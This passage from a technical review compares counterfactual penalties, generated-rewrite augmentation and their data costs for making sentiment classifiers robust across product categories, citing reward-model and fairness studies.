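*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalties to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It reports that the penalties reduced several biases, including a preference for long answers. Because length has many possible values, the paper sorts answers into groups by length and compares every pair of groups. Ten product categories would need 45 comparisons, or 90 for the conditional penalty, which is still little computation compared with training the model. Small training batches are a bigger problem,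 because a batch may contain only one or two positive phone reviews, too few for a reliable comparison.

When texts come in pairs, training can directly compare a model's predictions for the two texts in each pair. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, made the model more helpful but less consistent in how it treated the two versions of a prompt. All four of their methods slowed this growth in bias without preventing it.

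The simplest of these methods penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on tests with fixed answers but much less well on free-form writing, where the model's output still included remarks about the person's race or gender. Sentiment classification has fixed answers, so the method might suit it. But Demir and colleagues could use a short set of rules to turn a text about a woman into one about a man, and there are no such rules for turning a knife review into a phone review. If changing the product also turned praise into a complaint, the penalty would push the classifier to make the same prediction for both.

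### Data, cost and evidence

| | Adding successful attacks | Adding rewrites of all reviews | Penalising the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled reviews | 160,000 in the CAT-Gen experiment | 100 in DoCoGen's | Enough of each sentiment in every category |
| Other data | 600,000 reviews with known categories | About 104,000 unlabelled reviews | None |
| Extra work | Train a generator, then search for attacks | Train a generator and write 16 versions per review | Add a term to the loss and tune $\lambda$ |
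| Effect of a changed sentiment | Wrong labels, concentrated by the search | Wrong labels, fewer of them | None, as there are no rewrites |
| Tested on | More attacks from the same generator | Real reviews from other categories | Artificial spellings, and tasks where sentiment was irrelevant |

The evidence for DoCoGen is the most relevant, because Calderon and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers on real reviews of other products. The gains were modest, and the classifiers were much weaker than current ones. CAT-Gen's gain is far larger but is little evidence of how well a classifier would handle texts that CAT-Gen didn't generate. The penalties are the easiest to use for a shop that already has star ratings in every category, but the conditional penalty can't include a new category until customers have rated some of its products.

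Using a language model removes the need to train a generator, but the cost depends on how many reviews need rewriting. At Static Deceptor's price of about 1.5 cents per text, 12 rewrites of each of 100 reviews would cost $18. Nine rewrites of each of CAT-Gen's 160,000 labelled training reviews would cost about $21,600.
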